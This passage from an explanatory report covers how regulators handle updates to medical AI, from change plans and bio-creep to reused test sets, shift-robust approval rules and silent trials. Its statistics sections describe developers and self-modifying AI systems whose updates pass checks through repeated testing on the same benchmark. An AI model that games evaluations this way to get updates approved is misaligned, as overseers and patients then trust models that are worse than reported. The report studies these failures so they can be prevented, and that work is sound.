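| An upgrade to the imaging software shifts the model's scores | Set a new threshold for that software version | Yes, if the maker thought of thresholds |
| Hospitals adopt a new edition of diagnosis codes | Translate the new codes and retrain | Yes, and the date is usually known |
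| Specialists broaden the definition of the disease | Relabel the scans and retrain | Only if the acceptance tests can change too |
| A new disease leaves similar marks on the lungs | Unknown until doctors have studied it | Probably not |

The second row matches what happened in Grampian. A plan could have allowed a new threshold there for each software version, if the maker tested each threshold on enough local cancers. Collecting enough cases would still have taken time, because the service's own sample had too few cancers from the upgraded machines.

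A broader definition of the disease also makes the acceptance test out of date. Suppose 300 of the 9,500 test patients once counted as healthy have mild scarring that specialists now call disease. The approved model flags 60 of them, and a correctly retrained one flags 270. If the protocol still uses the old diagnoses, the 210 additional detections count as false alarms. Specificity falls from 90% to 87.8%, so the retrained model fails the 2-point limit because it follows the new definition. The maker could avoid this by planning for updated diagnoses, but the regulator would then have to approve using a definition that nobody has written yet.

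In the case in the last row, a plan may not help. For example, a new virus might leave survivors with scars that the lung model mistakes for the disease. Retraining on more scans might not help if the two kinds of scar look alike. The best repair might be to add the patient's history of infection as an input, but the maker's plan lists only retraining. The maker would have to file a new application, and while it waited, it could warn doctors, restrict the model's use or withdraw it.

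Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more generally in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They argue that a plan can cover only changes that the maker anticipates when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate what will change. They also think that plans don't suit models that learn continuously in an open-ended way. The authors' affiliations include the device maker Philips, which would presumably benefit from more flexible rules, but the point about anticipation follows from how plans work.

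A plan also doesn't ensure that anyone notices when the model needs repair. Section 515C allows the maker to release a planned change without a new application, but doesn't require it to make the change. If the lung model's sensitivity fell at a hospital that never checked it, the approved retraining would go unused.

### Broad and narrow lists

The maker of the lung model could prepare for more surprises by listing more changes, such as new inputs, local thresholds, different network designs and new image formats, but each optional change doubles the number of possible versions of the product. Five changes allow 32 versions, including the original, and ten allow 1,024. Some changes may interact, and the reviewer has to judge the combinations before any of the modified models exist.

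The IMDRF suggests that a plan with a limited number of changes is easier to review. It notes that some regulators must decide on an application within a fixed time, whether or not it includes a plan. Including a plan also means more work for makers at the start, which may delay the launch. To avoid this, a maker can leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with the first later change that needs approval.

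A narrow plan is easier to check but goes out of date sooner. If the lung model's plan names two scanner models, it does not cover a third that hospitals buy later. Every such gap leads to a new application, which the plan was meant to avoid.

The supporters' case rests largely on the burden of those applications. Carvalho and colleagues count 1,678 devices that had received premarket approval by the end of 2024, and 53,315 supplements that their makers had filed for later changes. That is about 32 per device (the paper gives 3,177, evidently because of a misplaced decimal point). Most of these devices have nothing to do with AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how often makers would update their models. Still, approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, and data that could improve a model may go unused in the meantime. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*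 also warns that, without well-designed plans, regulatory review could become a bottleneck for surgical AI that improves through repeated updates.

These arguments are strongest for routine repairs that the maker will need many times. They do not answer Freyer and colleagues' objection about unforeseen changes. Freyer and colleagues also report that American makers have only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept, so the regulator may reject a broad plan.

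A maker can get some of the benefits of both by describing a class of changes instead of individual ones. The lung model's plan could cover scanners from any manufacturer, as long as each passes a test with 150 diseased patients. The reviewer would only need to judge whether that test is good enough for any future scanner. This works for scanners because the repair and the test are much the same each time. It would be hard to write a single test that suited a new scanner, a new input and a new network design.

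### International and Australian rules

N90, the IMDRF's document of August 2026, has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance, but confusingly uses the name "Change Plan" for the second part, which corresponds to the FDA's modification protocol. N90 covers only software and does not specify which particular changes a regulator should accept. It gives the example of retraining a model with newer data to extend it to more of an existing patient population, which may be suitable for a plan if the patients already fall within the intended use.

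Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has drafted guidance that follows the IMDRF's but is much more specific. A plan must state which variables may change, how far, and what is excluded. The TGA would accept retraining if the maker defines the data, the minimum performance and the signs of drift that would trigger it. It would also accept a plan to make an X-ray program compatible with two more models of X-ray system within three years.

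The Australian draft excludes "broad, open-ended changes such as 'future improvements'". It also excludes unanticipated changes made in response to complaints, safety signals or poor performance in use, unless the plan explicitly defined them. Poor performance after release is the usual sign of a harmful distribution shift, so a repair for an unforeseen shift is clearly excluded unless the plan listed it.

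Even some foreseeable repairs might not qualify. The draft bars changes to safety-critical features, including changes to clinical decision logic or the behaviour of alerts. Moving a threshold changes which patients a model flags, so a strict reader could exclude the threshold change that worked in Grampian even if the maker had listed it. The TGA does not discuss that case, but its example for laboratory software lets a maker update the algorithm's parameters only if the clinical decision thresholds stay fixed.

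In Australia, a maker can also use a plan that a foreign regulator has approved, but only if the same regulator's approval supports its Australian application. The TGA would normally not examine the plan in detail unless it selects the application for an audit or review. The plan should explain why the data for retraining and testing are relevant to Australian patients, clinics and equipment, but in many cases the TGA might not check that explanation before the product goes on sale.

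When a maker certified directly by the TGA releases a substantial change under an accepted plan, it must notify the agency, which records the change without assessing it further. The TGA may later ask for evidence that the maker followed the protocol, including any failed tests and how the maker blocked the release of changes that failed.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, high-risk AI systems have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the AI Act's requirements. Most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under device law count as high-risk. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

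A maker can therefore avoid a new assessment by defining future changes at the first one and including them in the technical documentation. But the Act does not specify how much detail this requires, as Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A 40-page protocol with test sets and margins describes a planned change, but so does the sentence "We will retrain the model each year on new scans", and the text of the Act does not establish whether that sentence would be enough.

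Until European standards settle the matter, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This approach is cautious, but if it also applied to planned retraining, the exception would cover little retraining, because makers usually retrain a model to change its performance. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the planned guidance.

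Makers of medical devices have some time before the question becomes urgent. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 came into force three days later. It kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the high-risk requirements. These now apply from August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as prioritising emergency calls.

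European device law is a further obstacle because it has its own test for significant changes. A planned update might not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act but still need a new assessment under device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to device law as well. Freyer and colleagues report that the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026. They welcome the idea but think it would solve only part of the problem.

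### Fibresolve version 2

One published example of a planned update involves Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its maker, IMVARIA, obtained FDA authorisation for version 1 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan and lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations.

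Version 1 analyses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out), and combines its result with the original network's. If any of these additional inputs is missing, the program uses version 1.

The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres, 83 of whom had the disease. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases, an unusually strong reference standard. The plan allowed a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The new version also had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

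| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed comfortably. The 10-point margin was generous, since losing that much sensitivity would have meant missing about eight more patients, nearly a quarter of those version 1 had found. But judging by the confidence interval, any real loss in patients like these is probably much smaller, about one point. Both intervals also include zero, so the test does not establish that version 2 is better.

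The gains are small in absolute terms. Version 2 detected three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false positives. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended, version 2 detected 23 of 40 patients with the disease, and the earlier version detected 22. Both versions detected only 11.8% of the patients with the disease whose breathing was still fairly good.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a p-value of 1.00 from a McNemar test, which compares paired results. The test seems to have compared only the number of patients each version flagged, which the published figures imply was 63 for both, so the result is not strong evidence that the versions are equally accurate. Comparing accuracy would be more informative. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the same figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If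 the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

When both versions are tested on the same patients, neither can score better because it happened to get easier cases, so even a modest sample can reveal a difference between them. The result is good evidence that the update did not seriously worsen performance on the kind of patient in the original test.

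This test is much weaker evidence about patients today. The 300 cases came from registries and trials that ran from 2005 to 2018, so even the newest scans were more than seven years old when the paper appeared in July 2026. The cohort included 23 scanner models, but none that reached hospitals after 2018, and no patients with lung damage from COVID-19. The test could not have detected a recent change that made both versions worse.

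Version 2 also depends on a measurement that version 1 did not need. The breathing test was available for 90% of the cohort but only 63% of the training cases, and the share in current practice could differ from both. A hospital that adopted version 2 but rarely recorded the test would, in effect, mostly be using version 1.

Reusing the cohort is also a concern because the developers knew how version 1 had performed on these patients when they developed version 2, even though they had kept the patients out of the training data. Such knowledge can influence which ideas a team pursues, even without access to individual cases. The paper acknowledges that this was not a new, independent external validation, and defends the approach as far more efficient than a new clinical study for each update. It is, but it also saves the company money. Carvalho and colleagues describe a retraining process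 that instead tests the modified model on a mixture of old and new cases. The old cases would show whether the update had made existing performance worse, and recent ones could show whether it worked on current patients.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a change plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and concluded that makers must face barriers not yet identified.

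Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), but Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans in all the years up to the end of 2024. Both counts can't be right if they were counting the same thing. Inconsistent public records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary.

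Uptake seems to be growing, since 22 of those 34 devices received clearance in 2025. Their plans mostly list retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. Makers can foresee these types of changes, so the plans are being used where they should work best. The counts don't measure how many updates makers have released under their plans, or how often a maker needed a change that its plan did not include.

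Public information about the plans is often incomplete. Among the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of modifications, but only 72% also had the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. In the radiology study, no public summary described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Makers may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital reading the summary could not tell how far the model's performance would have to fall before the maker used the plan to fix it.

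## Statistical rules for accepting repeated updates

A change plan can let a maker release many updates, with acceptance criteria that apply to each one separately. The model can therefore get steadily worse even though every update passes its test.

Suppose a plan accepts an update if sensitivity or specificity falls by less than 10 points from the previous version and the other measure improves. The original lung model has 90% for both. The first update has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 91%, so it passes. The second has 82% for both, so it gains a point of sensitivity, loses 9 points of specificity and also passes, even though it is 8 points worse than the original on both measures. On the original test scans, it would find 410 patients with the disease instead of 450 and raise 1,710 false alarms instead of 950. If the maker repeated this pair of steps four more times, all ten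 updates would pass, but both measures would fall to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

This example does not involve chance, so larger test sets would not help. The second update fails if it is compared with the original model, because neither measure has improved.

Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator for the next generation of trials (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that choosing a non-inferiority margin does not prevent such a decline on average. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the comparator's original trials against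 placebo, which is similar to comparing the lung model with its first version.

### Approval as a series of tests

Feng, Emerson and Simon argue in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021) that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because software is quick and easy to change. The maker also sees the result of each test before proposing the next update. Some updates may not be meant to help patients, since companies have used pointless product changes to extend patents or make their products harder for competitors to match.

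The paper treats approval as online hypothesis testing, meaning that candidates arrive one at a time and nobody knows how many there will be. At each step, the maker proposes a new model and collects labelled cases from use, and an automatic policy then decides whether to approve the model. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is not an acceptable update, and the policy approves it only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A test at the 5% level gives an unacceptable candidate at most a 5% chance of approval.

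A new model f′ is an acceptable update to a reference model f if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k

Here m_k is a model's true performance on measure k, such as sensitivity, and ε_k is the non-inferiority margin for that measure. Bio-creep is possible because acceptability is not transitive. In the example, the first update is acceptable compared with the original and the second is acceptable compared with the first, but the second is not acceptable compared with the original. Margins of zero would make acceptability transitive, but the policy would then reject a model that found many more patients if its specificity fell by half a percentage point.

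Two simple policies, Reset and Baseline, use different reference models. Reset compares each candidate with the most recently approved version, which permits the decline in the example. Baseline compares each candidate with the original, which prevents performance from falling below the original's but can lose later improvements. If the lung model had improved to 95% sensitivity and specificity, Baseline could still accept a version with 91% sensitivity and 85% specificity, because the original had only 90% sensitivity.

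Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. They then limit the expected bad approval count:

BAC_W(T) = expected number of bad approvals in the last W steps before time T

To keep this number low, their policy uses gate-keeping, which means testing each candidate against all approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. The repeated tests don't require a stricter threshold, because a bad candidate must pass the test against the first version to which it is unacceptable, and the chance of that is no higher than that test's significance level. The sequence also includes candidates still waiting for a decision, since one of them may be approved first.

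The policy can test a candidate several times as data come in, up to a maximum waiting time. Each look at the data gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck, so the policy uses a group-sequential test, which divides the permitted error among the looks according to a schedule fixed in advance.

The last part is an error budget, managed by alpha-investing. Suppose the policy may make at most 0.2 bad approvals, on average, in any 15 steps. Testing a new candidate uses some of this budget, and the policy gets it back once that test leaves the 15-step window. Divided evenly, the budget allows each candidate to be tested at about the 1.3% level. Testing 15 bad candidates at the 5% level would produce 0.75 bad approvals on average.

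The limit applies to a moving window, not to the product's whole life. Over 100 steps, a budget of 0.2 per 15 steps permits more than one bad approval on average. An infinite window would set a lifetime limit, but spent budget would never return, so later candidates would have almost no chance of approval.

A second policy gives the maker extra budget whenever a model proves superior to the current benchmark, and that model then becomes the new benchmark. The policy limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of benchmarks. Feng and colleagues did not use the number of approvals in this ratio because a maker could inflate it by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other. Under the 10-point rule, for example, a maker could alternate between a model with 82% sensitivity and 90% specificity and one with 90% sensitivity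 and 82% specificity.

### Simulated makers

Feng and colleagues simulated several kinds of maker, with a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. They ran each Reset and Baseline test at the 5% level and gave the error-budget policies a budget of 0.2 over 15 steps.

In one simulation, the maker tried to cause bio-creep. For 200 steps, it proposed models that were 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In a second, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps until step 100. In a third, the maker kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing dataset for 40 steps. The table gives averages over 50 runs from the preprint by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based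 Software as a Medical Device*. Each cell shows sensitivity, then specificity.

| Policy | Declining proposals, at the end | Alternating proposals, at the end | Growing dataset, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% / 78.7% | 69.7% / 69.7% | 57.4% / 68.8% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% / 71.2% | 92.2% / 92.8% |
| Reset | 71.5% / 71.9% | 80.1% / 80.1% | 84.0% / 87.9% |
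| Baseline | 77.9% / 77.8% | 74.9% / 74.9% | 84.5% / 88.4% |
| Error budget | 77.8% / 78.1% | 79.9% / 79.9% | 82.5% / 85.8% |
| Error budget with benchmarks | 77.7% / 78.2% | 79.9% / 79.9% | 82.5% / 85.8% |

With declining proposals, Reset approved about nine updates per run and lost roughly 7 points on both measures. The error-budget policies approved about one update and lost about a point. With alternating proposals, Reset did well. Baseline did badly because, once the model had improved, almost every proposal was better than the original, and it approved about 42 of them. Each simple policy therefore works only for some makers, and a regulator approving a plan does not know what the maker will propose.

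In the last column, where nearly every update was an improvement, the error budget made the stricter policies slower to approve updates, and their averages were 1.5 to 2 points below Reset's. But by the final step, every policy that allowed updates had reached about 95% on both measures.

The makers in these simulations were hypothetical, so the results show that bio-creep can happen under plausible rules, but not how often it happens to products on the market.

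### When the population changes

Feng and colleagues prove their guarantees for a constant population and data source. They also assume that the monitoring data represent current patients and that predictions don't alter outcomes, which would exclude a sepsis alert that prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. They consider three cases to examine what happens when the population changes.

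In the mildest case, the distribution of patients and outcomes is roughly stable, so recent data are a fair guide to the near future and the error rates should be close to their limits.

In the next case, the distribution changes but the rankings do not, so any update that was acceptable before the change is still acceptable after it. For example, an upgrade to a scanner's software might lower the sensitivity of every version of the lung model by 5 points. Group-sequential tests can then make too many errors, because they pool data from different periods as if performance had stayed the same. Feng and colleagues suggest testing each period separately and combining the p-values. In their simulation of this case, the error rate was 0.02, the same as with no change.

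In the hardest case, the models' ranking changes, and an ordinary shift in the data can cause this. Suppose the original lung model is correct for 90% of scans from old scanners and 70% of scans from new ones, while a retrained version is correct for 86% and 90%. The original is more accurate only while new scanners supply less than a sixth of the scans. If their share rises past that soon after a test, the test would favour the wrong model for the following year, however many cases it included.

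Past data then no longer help predict future performance. It also becomes unclear what counts as a bad approval, because an update that looks bad next month may be the best choice the month after. Feng and colleagues simulated this with models whose performance rose and fell in cycles that were out of step. Every proposal was worse on average than the version in use, but some looked better at certain times. The error-budget policy approved fewer than one update per run on average, yet it ended with about 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. Some of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over all 100 steps, the figures were 69% and 71%.

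They recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before relying on such a policy, for instance by tracking a moving average of the performance of every model proposed so far, including the rejected ones. (Control charts serve a similar purpose for a model already in use.) Even if rankings have been stable so far, this check cannot rule out that the next scanner will reverse them. They also suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

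This limit is important for change plans because a main reason to retrain a model is that its data have changed. The paper warns that bio-creep is a bigger problem when updates are designed to follow changes over time.

### Reusing one test set

The policies described so far test each candidate on data collected after the maker proposed it, which requires many new labelled cases. The 200-step simulation used 200 new cases at the first step and ten more at each step after that, for a total of 239,000. The lung model's plan requires 150 patients with the disease for each new type of scanner, and the maker might have to establish the diagnosis for about 3,000 people to find them.

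Makers therefore have good reason to reuse a test set, as IMVARIA did for the second version of Fibresolve. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a research project with the University of California San Francisco in which reuse is one of the two main problems. It notes that collecting a new dataset for every modification may be impractical when most are minor or follow each other quickly.

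An ordinary test assumes that the test cases did not influence the choice of candidate. This is true the first time a maker uses a test set, but once the maker knows the result, its next candidate may depend on it. Suppose that, by chance, the healthy patients in the lung model's test set have unusually bright scans. A version that treats brightness as a sign of health scores well, so the maker keeps it and develops later versions that rely on brightness even more. The test score keeps rising while the model gets worse for other patients.

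In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, simulated a developer who did this deliberately. The developer started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer never saw the cases or the scores, only whether each change had passed. When each test ran at the 10% level with no correction, the rule approved at least one inferior model in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the rule indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

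Sequestering the test data, as the FDA's guidance on change plans recommends, therefore does not fully solve the problem, because every pass or fail still reveals something about the hidden cases. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that makers of generative AI devices could rerun a benchmark on modified versions. This would raise the same problem if the benchmark stayed unchanged.

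A rule can correct for reuse of test data if it allows for every sequence of pass-or-fail results the developer might receive. The developer may propose a different model after a pass than after a fail, so 15 rounds contain 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance evenly among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, which is so strict that good updates often fail. The 2022 paper improves on this by recycling the share of the allowance from each update that passes to the tests that follow. It also accounts for successive versions of a model usually making similar errors. Its best method requires the developer to describe in advance how they would retrain the model if they ignored the test results, and a change plan already contains much of that description.

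In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, where most updates were improvements, the even split approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The final model's AUROC was 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the even split. All these methods assume that the test cases are a random sample from the population on which the model will be used. If hospitals replace their scanners, the correction still prevents overfitting to the old test set, but a pass only shows that the update is better for the old population.

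A more recent method has the same limit. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change against a fixed benchmark. In round t, after p approvals and with K candidates per round, REUSE tests each candidate with an error allowance of

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

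where α is the total allowance and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways that p of the earlier rounds could have ended in approval. With a total of 5% and one candidate per round, the first candidate gets 1.25%. A candidate in the tenth round, after three approvals, gets about one chance in 3.7 million. If the whole allowance goes to the test, and the old and new versions disagree on 100 cases, the new version must be right about 62 of them in the first round and 76 in the tenth. REUSE thus never runs out of allowance, but later updates have to be much better to pass.

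Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies land by forest type. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and REUSE checked them all on the same 2,000 cases. Over 30 runs, a rule that accepted the best-scoring change made 75 false approvals, about 19% of its approvals, while REUSE made none. But the final programs had nearly equal gains, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the false approvals evidently did little harm. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. For a medical device, a single false approval could matter more, since patients would depend on that version until it was replaced.

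### Rules that allow for shift

Some methods allow the population to change, but only within limits that someone must set. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) assumes that no model's average loss, a measure of its error, can change by more than a known amount V between recent steps and the next one. The method also needs fresh labelled cases at every step and a model that can abstain, for which it incurs a fixed penalty.

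The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves everything, one always abstains, and others rely to varying degrees on past performance. They start with equal weights. After each batch of cases, the method reduces each strategy's weight according to its loss, and the model in use is a mixture based on the current weights. If the maker chooses the settings correctly, the average loss over the whole period stays below the loss from always abstaining plus a margin, whatever updates the maker proposes. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one limits only the average loss, so individual updates can still be bad.

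Feng tested the method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital. When the model was left unchanged, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The method kept the average loss at around 0.08. Approving every quarterly retraining did slightly better, at 0.075, but that strategy offers no protection when retraining makes the model worse. The test was also fairly easy, because the hospital had shifted the dates at random within a year to protect privacy, which would have blurred any sudden change.

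The weak point is that a maker has to choose V before release, without knowing how large the shifts will be. A small V would probably have failed in Grampian, where Mia's recall rate more than doubled after a software upgrade. But a V large enough to cover such jumps makes the guarantee too loose to be useful.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which concerns decision systems built on language models, instead divides use into regimes. Its guarantee on when the system may answer requires the cases within a regime to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A separate gate for updates compares the old and new versions on held-out cases where they disagree. If the new version is no better on these cases, the gate accepts it at most 10% of the time. But this limit applies to each update separately. If the maker proposed ten such updates and tested each on fresh cases, the chance of accepting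 at least one could reach 65%.

Real data can badly violate the assumptions behind such guarantees. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) examined rules of this kind on real streams of forecasts. The rules were "anytime-valid", meaning their error limits should hold however often someone checks the data. Yet the alarms kept going off, and the automatic response to them did damage. Another type of detector also raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends reporting how often a system raises alarms on clean data, so that users can see whether the guarantee holds in practice.

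*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) presents a guarantee that covers an unlimited number of updates. It applies to AI systems that carry out statistical tests, such as tests of whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of its active substance as the original. The guarantee concerns false positives, which in this example means declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not.

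The continual validation method freezes each proposed version and simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is "not equivalent". It then calculates an upper confidence limit on the version's false-positive rate in each simulated scenario and rejects the update if any limit is too high. The error allowance for update number r is proportional to 1/r², so the allowances have a finite sum even over infinitely many updates. In the paper's examples, the chance of ever releasing a version with a false-positive rate above 4.52% in any tested scenario is at most 0.5%.

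A medical device maker could also divide its error allowance this way, but each reduction would require more patients with confirmed diagnoses. Continual validation needs only more computer time, and the number of simulated datasets it needs grows slowly as updates accumulate. Each update is tested on new datasets, so no version can overfit to them.

In each of 20 runs of the drug example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates, one per round. With no validation, every run released a version with a false-positive rate above the 5% target, and the highest rate was 9.8%. Every run also released such a version when an update only had to detect more true equivalences to be accepted. With a fixed benchmark, 20% of runs did. With continual validation, no run did, and the final versions still had 82% of the power (the ability to detect true equivalence) that an ideal choice of updates would have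 achieved.

The paper suggests that continual validation could be used to evaluate updates under change plans, but the method's guarantee covers only data that follow one of the simulated scenarios. In tests on 690 scenarios outside the validation set, the false-positive rate stayed within 5% in at least 666. The exceptions reached 5.8% and occurred when volunteers dropped out for reasons related to their results, in two datasets that the validation had not used. Drug studies of this kind follow a standard design, so statisticians can simulate them realistically. For the lung model, the maker would have to simulate scans from hospitals and scanners it had never seen, which requires knowledge of the deployment data that it lacked when it wrote the plan.

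## Staged deployment

A rule for accepting updates needs test cases that resemble the patients on whom the model will be used. Before release, the maker of the lung model has no such cases from most of the hospitals that will use it. The maker can collect some through staged deployment, releasing the model in steps and taking each step only if the results so far are good enough.

Once the model is running at a new hospital and doctors have confirmed the diagnoses, the maker has labelled cases from the deployment distribution and can count the model's errors without assuming anything about how the data have shifted. The first patients bear the most risk, so the early stages protect them by hiding the model's output from doctors or having doctors check it closely.

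A plan for the lung model might look like this, with invented limits.

| Stage | Starts when | Measures | Stops if | Leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial at four new hospitals | The model has passed its held-out test | Share of scans flagged, missing data, processing time, early accuracy | The model flags over 28% of scans (twice the share in the test), or over 2% of scans fail to process | How doctors respond to the output |
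| Local validation at the same hospitals | The software runs reliably | Sensitivity and specificity against confirmed diagnoses, and the best local threshold | No threshold gives at least 85% for both | How doctors respond, and any later change at the hospital |
| Supervised use at the same hospitals | Each hospital has a threshold that works | How often doctors follow or overrule the model, delays, errors | The model contributes to serious harm | Whether patients do better than they would have without the model |
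| Randomised or stepped rollout at 20 hospitals | Doctors use the model as intended | Patients' outcomes with and without the model | Outcomes cross a limit for harm fixed in advance | Very rare failures, and hospitals unlike these 20 |
| General release | The rollout shows a benefit | Performance and incidents at every hospital | Performance leaves its preset limits | Changes that have not happened yet |

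Published schemes divide the process differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, from retrospective development to surveillance after release. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on reproductive health, also proposes suspending a system whenever its required inputs are unavailable.

### Silent trials

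In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while researchers hide its output from the people treating the patients. This can reveal problems that are not visible in old records. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that a variable may appear in past records but arrive too late for the model to use. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, adds that developers may have excluded patients based on information that was not available at the time. For example, the lung model's developers might have dropped every patient who later turned out to have pneumonia, but a hospital cannot do that on the day of the scan.

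A silent trial in Toronto revealed a failure that would have made a model useless. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on images of 523 kidneys in new patients without telling the doctors the results. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

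The researchers first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average instead of 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which its AUROC was 0.92.

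The researchers needed a second trial because they had already tried several fixes on the first trial's cases. The second trial also showed that the threshold was still too sensitive. It was meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but the model caught 99% and wrongly flagged 48% of unobstructed ones.

Other hospitals have used silent trials for more routine purposes. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts length of stay on 1,052 admissions to its heart services in the first half of 2024 and compiled the results monthly, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS evaluation of a chest X-ray program used its silent phase to choose settings and prepare safety documents.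 Campanella and colleagues wrote reusable software for silent trials in pathology, and three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a lung-cancer mutation from tissue slides.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against a clinical ground truth at the site. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is developing some, and its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

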